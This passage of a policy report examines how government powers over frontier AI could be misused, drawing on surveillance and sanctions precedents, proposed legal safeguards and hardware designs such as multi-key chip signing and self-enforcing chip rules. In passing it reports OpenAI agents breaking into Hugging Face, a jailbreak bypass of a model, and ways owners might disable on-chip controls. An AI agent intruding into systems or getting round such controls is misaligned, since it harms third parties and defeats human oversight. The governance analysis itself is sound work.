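American carriers later had a similar problem. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires them to make their networks tappable. In a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, hackers sponsored by China broke into at least eight telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, according to BGR's *AT&T, Verizon, And T-Mobile Customers Should Be Worried About The FCC's Ruling*. The intrusions became public in 2024. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025)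 says that the hackers gained access to lawful federal requests for wiretaps and data. A foreign government could learn from such requests which of its spies the FBI was watching. A compute registry would hold information about AI developers that would interest a foreign government just as much.

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) argues that the earlier ruling misread the law. The commission said it would rely on narrower rules and cooperation with the companies. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, saying that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers, according to Nextgov's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued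 under Biden* (2025). The FCC may be right about the wording of the 30-year-old statute, but if so, the law requires companies to maintain an interception system without clearly requiring them to protect it.

### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one. A special court approves the agencies' procedures every year but doesn't approve individual targets. When one of these foreigners exchanges messages with an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI may then search the collected messages for that American's name or email address without asking a judge.

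FBI staff were supposed to search only when they could expect to find foreign intelligence or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. They often broke this rule. In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to the blogger Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign. Nobody outside the FBI had to approve these searches in advance. The court learned of them because the system kept logs and Justice Department reviewers reported violations. The opinion became public a year after it was written.

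An official sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives the number of FBI searches for Americans since then:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures include proper searches and count each search term only once, so they aren't comparable with the court's 278,000.

The number of FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data had already halved when Congress tightened the law in April 2024. FBI staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, write down their reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. Congress also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. In its statistical report for 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes much of the fall to the technical and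 policy controls and to staff having become more cautious (ODNI (2026)).

The 94% fall in searches over three years is the best evidence in any of these cases that internal controls can work. It is less clear how much misuse remains. The official sheet claims that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules, which would leave about 80 improper ones in 2025 if the rate applies to the same count. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) objects that outsiders can't verify the compliance record and that the programme's oversight bodies have been deliberately disabled. The fall in searches is too large to be explained by how they were counted, but the compliance rate is less reliable because the government calculates it.

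Congress had given Section 702 an expiry date, which forced the 2024 debate and the reforms that followed. In June 2026 the House voted 218 to 198 against extending the law again, and it expired. The interception continued because the court had already approved it until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some supporters wanted to renew the law through the annual defence bill before the Democrats took control of Congress. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that the new majority would probably reform it. An expiry date gives legislators leverage, but it may not stop a programme immediately.

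### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets an American president block foreigners' property and forbid Americans to do business with them. Congress passed it in 1977 to narrow older emergency powers, and it applies only when there is an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Presidents have mostly used it against hostile governments, terrorists and traffickers.

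On 6 February 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to authorize sanctions against the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Nine days before Trump's order, the Senate had blocked a bill that would have imposed similar sanctions. By the end of 2025, his administration had sanctioned eight of the Court's judges and three of its prosecutors.

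The administration argued that the Court had no authority over citizens of the United States or Israel, because neither country had joined it. Earlier administrations of both parties had also objected to the Court's claims of authority over citizens of non-member countries. But punishing judges for their rulings is far from what most people would call responding to an emergency. The law is so broad that Trump hardly had to stretch it, so this is a better example of a legislature writing loose rules than of officials breaking them.

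The order also put anyone who gave the sanctioned officials "technological support" at risk of penalties. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the Court as a whole, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the Court decided to disconnect him. A French judge, Nicolas Guillou, later said he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. People who deliberately break American sanctions can go to prison for up to 20 years, which gives companies a strong reason to cut off more than the law requires.

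Although the US sanctions on International Criminal Court officials were public, attempts to undo them had limited effect. President Biden lifted an earlier round in 2021, but President Trump imposed new ones after returning to office. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order against two American human rights advocates because it probably violated their freedom of speech. Her ruling did not help the sanctioned officials. As a partial remedy, the Court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

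A foreign AI developer that rents American chips could lose them in much the same way. An American developer is better protected, because this law targets foreign threats.

### Why nuclear safeguards mostly kept to their purpose

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. It does this in more than 180 countries, and there is little public evidence that anyone has used its inspections for any other purpose.

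Much of the work is bookkeeping. A government declares how much nuclear material each plant holds, and inspectors measure samples, attach seals and install cameras. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 508 kg, 2 kg is missing. Inspectors compare this 2 kg with the expected measurement error and with 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough plutonium for one bomb. They don't need to know the plant's customers or business plans.

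The IAEA's powers are narrow too. Its standard agreement, written in the early 1970s, obliges it to protect commercial secrets and to avoid interfering unnecessarily with a plant's work. A government can reject a particular inspector. The agency can't close a reactor, and its 35-member board can only report a violation to the UN Security Council and the agency's other members. The countries under inspection help run the agency, and most would resist if it started collecting unrelated secrets.

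The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles after the 1991 Gulf War, had fewer of these protections. Governments lent it many of its staff. In 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. That year the Security Council replaced the commission with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

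The IAEA's restraint helped Iraq hide a secret weapons programme before 1991, when inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared. The agency obtained wider inspection rights in 1997, but only in countries that agreed to them. Iran has accused the agency of leaking confidential information to Iran's enemies, which the agency denies.

Belfield's proposal for an "IAEA for AI" would borrow some of these features, and inspectors can count chips as well as plutonium. But the political protection might not carry over. The IAEA inspects governments, which can expel its inspectors, while a national compute registry would let a government inspect domestic companies, which have no such power.

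### What the cases can support

This report includes the financial, interception, surveillance and sanctions cases because something went wrong in each. They prove that misuse can happen under elected governments and help to show how, but they can't show how often it happens. Suppose the world has 200 comparable control systems. Whether 5% or 80% of them go badly wrong, a researcher could find four equally alarming scandals, because there would be ten to choose from in the first case and 160 in the second.

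The choice of cases can also understate abuse, because it would leave out any abuse that never came to light. A flawed update exposed the Athens taps, and the improper FBI searches left logs that reviewers could read. Quiet pressure on a bank or a cloud company may leave no such evidence.

To estimate how often control systems are abused, a researcher would have to list a whole group of them, such as every financial law that countries passed to satisfy the FATF, before knowing how each turned out, and then investigate each one in the same way. The FATF's evaluations could have supplied much of the evidence, but its evaluators rarely recorded abuses. The nuclear case can't be used to estimate the rate either, because it was included here for having gone fairly well.

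In Canada and The Hague, officials acted openly under statutes that they said authorized their actions. Private companies carried out the orders and had little reason to refuse. Misuse was easier to correct where the system kept detailed records and an outsider had the power to demand them, as with the FBI's searches. Reformers include such records among the legal safeguards they propose for AI.

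### Where AI differs

A frontier AI regulator would deal with far fewer targets than a bank regulator or the FBI. Auditors can look for suspicious patterns in thousands of searches, but they may find nothing conclusive in two inspections. Suppose three of six frontier developers have criticised the government, and officials inspect two of the six, both of them critics. If the officials had drawn the names from a hat, the chance of that result would be

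(3 ÷ 6) × (2 ÷ 5) = 20%,

so a judge couldn't rule out coincidence. On the other hand, a large developer can afford lawyers and will attract attention if it complains. Anthropic sued five days after it received notice of its blacklisting, while many of the non-profits in the FATF's study had no comparable means of fighting back.

Mistakes in either direction are also more serious with AI than in these older systems. A bank can release money it wrongly froze, but a regulator that wrongly approves a dangerous model might not be able to undo the harm. That risk is the best argument for giving officials stronger powers than the older systems needed. Wrongly shutting down a model could also hurt customers who had no part in the dispute.

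The remedies are weaker for AI mainly because they are slow and frontier models go out of date quickly. The FATF took more than seven years to revise its first correction, and Canada's protesters waited almost two years for a ruling.

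## Legal limits on who may use the tools, and for what

Legal safeguards must work fast to be much use to developers, because frontier models go out of date so quickly. After the June 2026 export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, think tanks, commentators and Anthropic proposed many of the same rules for how governments may restrict a model. Each rule would make some kind of abuse harder, but most would also slow an honest official in a real emergency.

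### A named purpose and a narrow trigger

Legislators can list the only purposes for which officials may use a power. A registry law could let officials use the registry only to find dangerous training runs, which would outlaw using it to choose targets for tax audits. Following such a limit takes an honest official almost no time, but it may leave officials powerless against a danger that legislators did not foresee. The limit also fails if the listed purpose is as broad as "national security", or if another statute allows the use it forbids.

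According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), the Commerce Department based the June order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Courts have not settled whether that law covers a foreigner's use of a chatbot. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency action of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the order a week later.

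Limiting a law to a named purpose does little if officials can use another law instead. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 is stricter. It would let only a judge suspend a model and would bar every department, agency and officer from doing so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* That clause would have ruled out the June order, but probably not the Pentagon's blacklisting, which did not suspend any model.

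A statute can also narrowly define the danger that officials must show before they act. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable and imminent danger that a model would cause more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. An official who disliked a model's answers about an election could hardly meet that test. But the list leaves out chemical weapons, and officials who expected 40 deaths could not act. Anthropic also drafted these high thresholds for a law that would apply to Anthropic itself.

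Even a narrow trigger relies on a forecast. An official can always claim that a model good at hacking might cause $1 billion of damage, and nobody can disprove it in advance. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that the government make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a public model. Such a finding is much harder to fake because the harm must already have begun, but for the same reason it could come too late if a model is helping someone design a pathogen.

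Legislators also have to decide which developers the law covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend a great deal on AI research, instead of models that took a great deal of computing to train. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Annual spending is also easier to establish than the number of operations, which depends on questions such as whether to include failed training runs. A hostile regulator could use any of these questions as a reason for an audit.

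### Written reasons and published rules

Officials who must give written reasons when they act can't easily substitute new ones later, because American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that, two days after the unexplained June order, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. If officials had been required to give written reasons with the order, they would have had to decide whether it rested on the model's danger or on the company's attitude.

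Officials can write their reasons in a few hours and put secret details in a classified annex. The safeguard fails when they repeat the words of the statute without giving any facts, or when they write the reasons after making the decision, as the Pentagon did with its risk memorandum on Anthropic.

Published rules help outsiders spot favouritism by letting them check whether officials treated two similar models alike. The Atlantic Council wants the rules to specify which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The Cato Institute wants public reasoning that industry and scientists can criticise. Full publication might help attackers, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asks only that safety evaluations be "as transparent as practicable".

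Officials can't publish a standard for approving models if they don't have one. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved. He expected the government to refuse every request until it had a standard. He was too pessimistic, since OpenAI reportedly got approval for GPT-5.6 in early July, but other developers couldn't tell from that approval how to get their own.

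The government could also publish its settlements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out Anthropic's commitments in his letter lifting the June order, but the Atlantic Council complains that the two sides negotiated them privately and that the next company has no clear guidance as a result. Publishing the full terms would also let outsiders check whether officials had asked for anything unrelated to the danger.

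### Review by a judge

A court can stop an order that has no basis in law or fact. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. Under its draft bill, Commerce officials who thought a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. The model would keep running while the judge considered the request.

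Requiring a judge's approval before officials can suspend a model could be dangerous if the threat was real, even though judges can act within hours when they have to. Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar compromise for AI would let officials suspend a model at once, but would end the suspension if no judge approved it within a week.

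Court review often fails because judges defer to the government on national security. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses a leading example, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach conflict resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such teaching, accepting that even peaceful help could free resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that courts may also accept uncertain future harms as a reason to restrict an AI model.

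Judges defer more readily to officials' predictions than to officials' interpretations of a statute. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a law means. A judge could therefore have ruled with some confidence on whether export law covers a chatbot, but might have hesitated to reject an official's forecast about hacking. Congress can reduce this deference by requiring the government to prove its case, as Rasser proposes. It could also let the judge appoint an independent technical expert.

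Developers might also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which makes courts very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from the case, prior restraint requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

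Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, and courts may allow it if four conditions hold:

1. The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. A court can review the decision.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

These conditions closely resemble what the critics of the June order want. But a licensing scheme doesn't need them if it is neutral about the content of speech, and nobody knows how far an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. They think it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A developer would therefore have a strong case if officials made a licence depend on its model's answers about a war, and a much weaker one if they made it depend on better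 protection against hacking.

### Pressure without an order

Officials might pressure a company informally and never issue an order that a court could review. The most useful precedent here is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, said that after a school shooting in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten those companies in order to punish or suppress the group's views.

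Judges decide whether an official persuaded or coerced a company by looking at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. If an official asked a cloud company about a customer that had criticised the government while the company was waiting for an export licence, judges could well find that coercive.

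The rule protects speech, so it would help less if officials pressed a developer for early access to a model for reasons unrelated to the developer's views. It is also difficult to prove that officials caused the harm. A few weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court threw out *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about government pressure on social media companies, because the people suing had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Requiring officials to record every request they make to an AI or cloud company would help a developer show that government pressure caused its harm. An official could still make a request by phone and not record it, but that would break a clear rule.

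### Expiry dates and votes in Congress

An automatic expiry date stops officials from leaving an order in force after the reason for it has gone. To renew it, they have to present evidence, which takes time they may need for the emergency itself. Expiry fails when renewal becomes routine. US presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. To prevent this, the Atlantic Council would allow renewal after 30 days only with new evidence.

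The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could also override a restriction, but *INS v. Chadha* (1983) greatly limits that power. Immigration authorities had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after he overstayed his student visa. The law allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision by itself, and the House did so. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional, because Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

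A president who supported an order would veto the measure cancelling it. Congress could then end the order only with two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, the numbers Wiblin gives in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the measure, and the House vote to override him was 248 to 181, well short of two-thirds.

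Congress can avoid this problem by requiring its approval from the start. A statute could provide that any order ends after ten days unless both houses pass a law extending it. The order would end on a date already fixed by the statute, so no single house would be cancelling it. The president would then need Congress's support to extend an order, whereas Congress would otherwise need the president's support to end one. However, a recess or a filibuster could prevent an extension and put a dangerous model back on sale. The safeguard would also do little if the president's party controlled both houses and approved whatever he asked for.

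### Dividing the decision

Several proposals would prevent the same person from judging the danger and ordering the remedy. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding against it. This would cause delays when the two agencies disagree. Companies might also tell CAISI less if its findings could lead to a ban, so the Atlantic Council says review thresholds should not depend on information that companies volunteer.

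This division is weaker than it looks, because both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, which Lutnick oversees. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that CAISI has stayed in the department through two name changes. In June Ball wrote that senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the time after Anthropic announced Mythos. Testers in that position would probably find it hard to contradict the secretary.

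Rasser would therefore create a statutory agency with protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check the specific claim made against a model and could then impose a temporary remedy. It would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline. Rasser answers the objection that industry would capture such an agency by arguing that a system that depends on personal access to a cabinet secretary is already captured. He points to June, when Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his researchers' findings directly to the treasury secretary. He has a point, but fixed terms may not protect the agency's leaders, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

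In *Locked Down*, Leicht makes the broadest case for dividing these powers. He thinks the American government will take more control over frontier AI whatever anyone says, because the risks are real and politicians will not want the blame for ignoring them. He would therefore divide the new powers between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside evaluators. He worries most that power will gradually shift towards the intelligence agencies. Once the important information is secret, they can argue that only they understand it. They may not need to block a model, since they can delay its release by testing it slowly.

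Leicht thinks good outside evaluators would weaken that argument. His examples are METR and Redwood Research, two private groups that examined what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He concedes that none of this is "government-proof", but he expects it to work because many officials would prefer not to make these decisions. His plan is therefore less suited to vindictive officials.

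Other proposals also include private auditors. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues for them on the grounds that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a technology that affects everything. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the legal website Just Security in November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue for constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

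An auditor makes it harder for an official to invent a test result. But Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their auditors directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient with the company. If the department can threaten to remove auditors from the register for disagreeing with it, they would also have a reason to side with the department. Auditors would see secret information about the models too, so each would need expensive security.

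### Testing the safeguards on the June order

The table shows estimates of how many days each safeguard would have cut from the June order's 18. The estimates assume that officials obeyed the rule, that a hearing or technical review before a shutdown took three days, and that Anthropic would still have finished its fix by 30 June.

| Safeguard | Days saved if the decision favoured Anthropic | Days saved if it favoured the government |
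|---|---|---|
| A judge must approve before the shutdown | 18 | 3 |
| A 72-hour technical review comes before the shutdown | 18 | 3 |
| The shutdown starts at once, and a judge rules within 7 days | 11 | 0 |
| Congress must approve within 10 days | 8 | 0 |
| The order expires after 14 days unless officials renew it | 4 | 0 |
| An ordinary lawsuit takes 17 days, as in California | 1 | 0 |
| The order expires after 30 days | 0 | 0 |
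| Congress can override the order by passing a law | 0 | 0 |

The time limits that reformers propose, 30 days from the Atlantic Council and 45 in the FRONTIER Act, are both longer than the June order lasted, so they would not have shortened it. A congressional override would not have ended it sooner either, because Congress would have had to pass a law, and probably defeat a veto, in less than three weeks.

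Written reasons would have saved two days at most, since Anthropic had already seen a report that it believed was behind the order. The table leaves out a named purpose and a narrow trigger because their effect depends on who applies them. If officials had faithfully applied the trigger in Anthropic's draft, they probably would not have issued the order, assuming the company was right about how little the bypass achieved. If they had misapplied it, Anthropic would have had to wait for a judge.

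A rule requiring proportionate remedies might have mattered most. Rasser suggests responding to a narrow jailbreak with a patch and closer monitoring, and using stronger measures for worse dangers. The government eventually accepted a patch, so this rule could have kept Fable 5 on sale throughout. Attackers would then have had up to 18 more days to use the known bypass. How much that would have mattered depends on whether the method would have worked on harder targets.

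A quick ruling would also have strengthened Anthropic's position in the negotiations. The developer in the earlier hypothetical shutdown would have accepted any concession that cost less than about $2.8 billion rather than wait for a court. If it expected to win, a guaranteed ruling within seven days would reduce that figure to about $180 million, so officials could extract much less from it.

### If the government ignores the law

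The hardest objection to answer is that legal limits bind only a government that obeys courts. A president prepared to defy the Supreme Court would not be deterred by the lack of a required written finding. Hegseth announced his ban on doing business with Anthropic without any statute authorizing it, and customers became nervous long before a judge ruled.

Legal limits can still make abuse harder. Officials need other people to carry out their orders, and most of those people would rather not break the law. If a statute required a judge's signature, a cloud company called by an official could ask to see the signature, and its lawyers would not have to guess whether the official's security claim was true. Officials who ignored the requirement would have to threaten the company openly. Getting the signature could also delay an order until it no longer served the official's purpose, such as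 taking a model offline before an election.

Personal liability is a weaker deterrent than it first appears. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo did not have to pay damages to the NRA, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. Federal officials may be harder to sue. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot claim damages from them for retaliation against speech unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. The president's power to pardon federal crimes also weakens criminal penalties. Kornbluh reports that in November 2026 Trump called a pardon for Nvidia's chief executive "always an option".

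Congress could let developers sue officials who knowingly misuse an AI safety control. A presidential pardon would not cancel a developer's claim for damages. The threat of a lawsuit might make honest officials hesitate in an emergency, so the law would have to protect anyone who followed the required steps and reasonably believed the evidence. It would deter officials who expected to be sued after leaving office, but not those who expected the government to stay in power and pay the damages for them.

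## Technical designs that divide or narrow control

Legal limits work only if officials obey them. Some engineers therefore want to build limits into the tools, so that an official who ignored the law still couldn't give an effective order. Their designs either divide the power to give orders among several people or narrow what an order can do. Most of these designs have not been built, and those that block abuse usually block some legitimate uses too.

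### Several keys instead of one

The simplest design replaces the single issuer of chip licences or stop orders with several keyholders. Under k-of-n approval, a chip carries out an order only if at least k of the n keyholders have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the procedure for firmware updates. The chip stores a list of authorised signers, computes a short fingerprint of the update and checks each signature against that fingerprint. It counts no more than one valid signature from each authorised signer and accepts the update once the count reaches k.

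Suppose there are five keyholders, three must sign, and a government has a 0.2 chance of capturing any one of them through threats, bribes or new appointments. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a chance. If the captures are independent, the chance that at least three keyholders fall is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.06.

A single keyholder would fall with a chance of 0.2, so dividing the key removes more than two-thirds of the risk. But captures are often not independent. Five offices that answer to the same president could all fall to one instruction. If there is a 0.1 chance of that, the total becomes

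0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 ≈ 0.15.

Most of the remaining risk comes from a weakness the keyholders share, and adding keyholders barely reduces it. With nine keyholders, five of whom must sign, the chance that enough of them are captured independently falls to 0.02, but the total risk falls only to 0.12. Choosing keyholders who live under different governments and have different employers would help more.

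An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. Three captured keyholders out of five could use one update to remove the other two and control the chips permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some kinds of update than for others. If all five keyholders had to approve any change to the list, and each had an independent 20% chance of being captured, the chance of losing control this way would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

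### Stopping chips or keeping them running

Requiring signatures from k of n keyholders can have opposite effects depending on whether the signatures stop chips or keep them running. If k signatures are needed to stop the chips, k captured keyholders can stop a lawful developer. If k signatures are needed to keep the chips running, n − k + 1 keyholders can stop the developer by refusing to sign. For example, when four of five keyholders must sign to keep chips running, two refusals are enough to stop them.

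The table uses the same illustrative chance of 0.2 and leaves out the shared weakness. The last column covers the opposite failure, in which a reckless developer or its friends capture the keyholders and use them to keep dangerous chips running.

| Rule for five keyholders | Chance that captured keyholders can stop a lawful developer | Chance that captured keyholders can protect a reckless one |
|---|---|---|
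| Three must sign to stop chips | 6% | 6% |
| Four must sign to stop chips | 0.7% | 26% |
| Three must sign to keep chips running | 6% | 6% |
| Four must sign to keep chips running | 26% | 0.7% |

Requiring several parties to agree therefore protects developers when the agreement is needed to stop a system, but exposes them when it is needed to run one. Belfield describes a rule of the second kind, in which several parties must sign before a frontier training run can begin, and compares it to "distributing a veto". If every party must sign, any one of them can hold up the run, so a government that wants to hurt a developer needs to gain control of only the weakest party.

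Of these designs, k-of-n approval is the closest to being ready. It uses standard cryptographic signatures, and the body that manages the internet's addresses already needs several outside volunteers to unlock its most important signing key. However, no leading AI chip is publicly known to accept commands from such a group. Its main safety drawback is delay, since officials who have found a dangerous model must persuade several keyholders before the control can be used.

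A determined owner might also try to disable the part of the chip that checks the signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in every chip, so that breaking one wouldn't free the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari places this kind of metering at the research stage, without working prototypes. If a government took control of the keyholders, the blocks would also make it harder for an honest developer to escape their control.

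### Signatures for every chip or none

Dividing a key among several holders doesn't stop them from agreeing to punish one company. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes an off switch for AI chips that can't single anyone out. He prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and offers the switch in case that isn't enough. Every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted module that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

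The signatures wouldn't be tied to particular devices, so once the three bodies had signed for a given week, their signatures would work in every chip in the world, and anyone could copy and share them. An official couldn't withhold them from one developer, because the developer could get them from a rival or a public website. The design also makes it hard to exempt armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

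Since all three bodies must sign, a single refusal would stop every chip that has the module. With the same 0.2 chance of capture for each body, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A government that captured one could stop the chips, but this would also harm its own companies, allies and army. It could still threaten to do so, and the threat would be most credible if its country had few AI chips to lose.

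Accidents may be a bigger problem than malice. If each body missed one week in a hundred, because of a budget dispute or a broken computer, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be

1 − 0.99^156 ≈ 79%.

If each signer missed only one week in a thousand, the chance of a stoppage would still be 14%. Letting chips run for four weeks after the last signature would prevent most of these stoppages, but would delay a deliberate shutdown by up to four weeks.

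Buterin's design cannot be used against a particular offender, such as a smuggler, so it suits only an emergency that threatens everybody. He wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare. He calls the switch a stopgap because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

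His proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay, and nobody has announced a chip that implements it. Even if manufacturers began adding the module now, chips already sold would lack it and keep running. Petrie and Aarne use figures from Epoch AI to estimate that an old generation of chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Until the older chips become obsolete, the switch probably couldn't achieve a 90% cut.

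Even strong supporters of a global off switch see political danger in it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect uncontrolled AI development to end in catastrophe, so they want governments to build the means for a worldwide halt. Yet they rate the risk of bad "lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium under their own plan. They give the same rating to the present light-touch approach and a high one to a race led by the American government. These ratings are judgements rather than calculations.

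### Rules that the chip enforces itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let a chip check rules locally, without an official having to watch it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and examines what goes in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and wipes their secret keys if anyone tries to open it. The enclosure's tamper detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

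The idea comes from David Dalrymple, one of the co-authors. In his original version, the chip would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself and never report to anyone. Governments wouldn't need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could add a secret reporting function.

A system like that would block most of the abuses in the earlier sections. It would have no registry from which an official could choose a target, and no channel for ordering one company's chips to stop. The same rules would apply to everyone, though an official with influence over them could still try to draft a rule that only a particular developer's methods would break.

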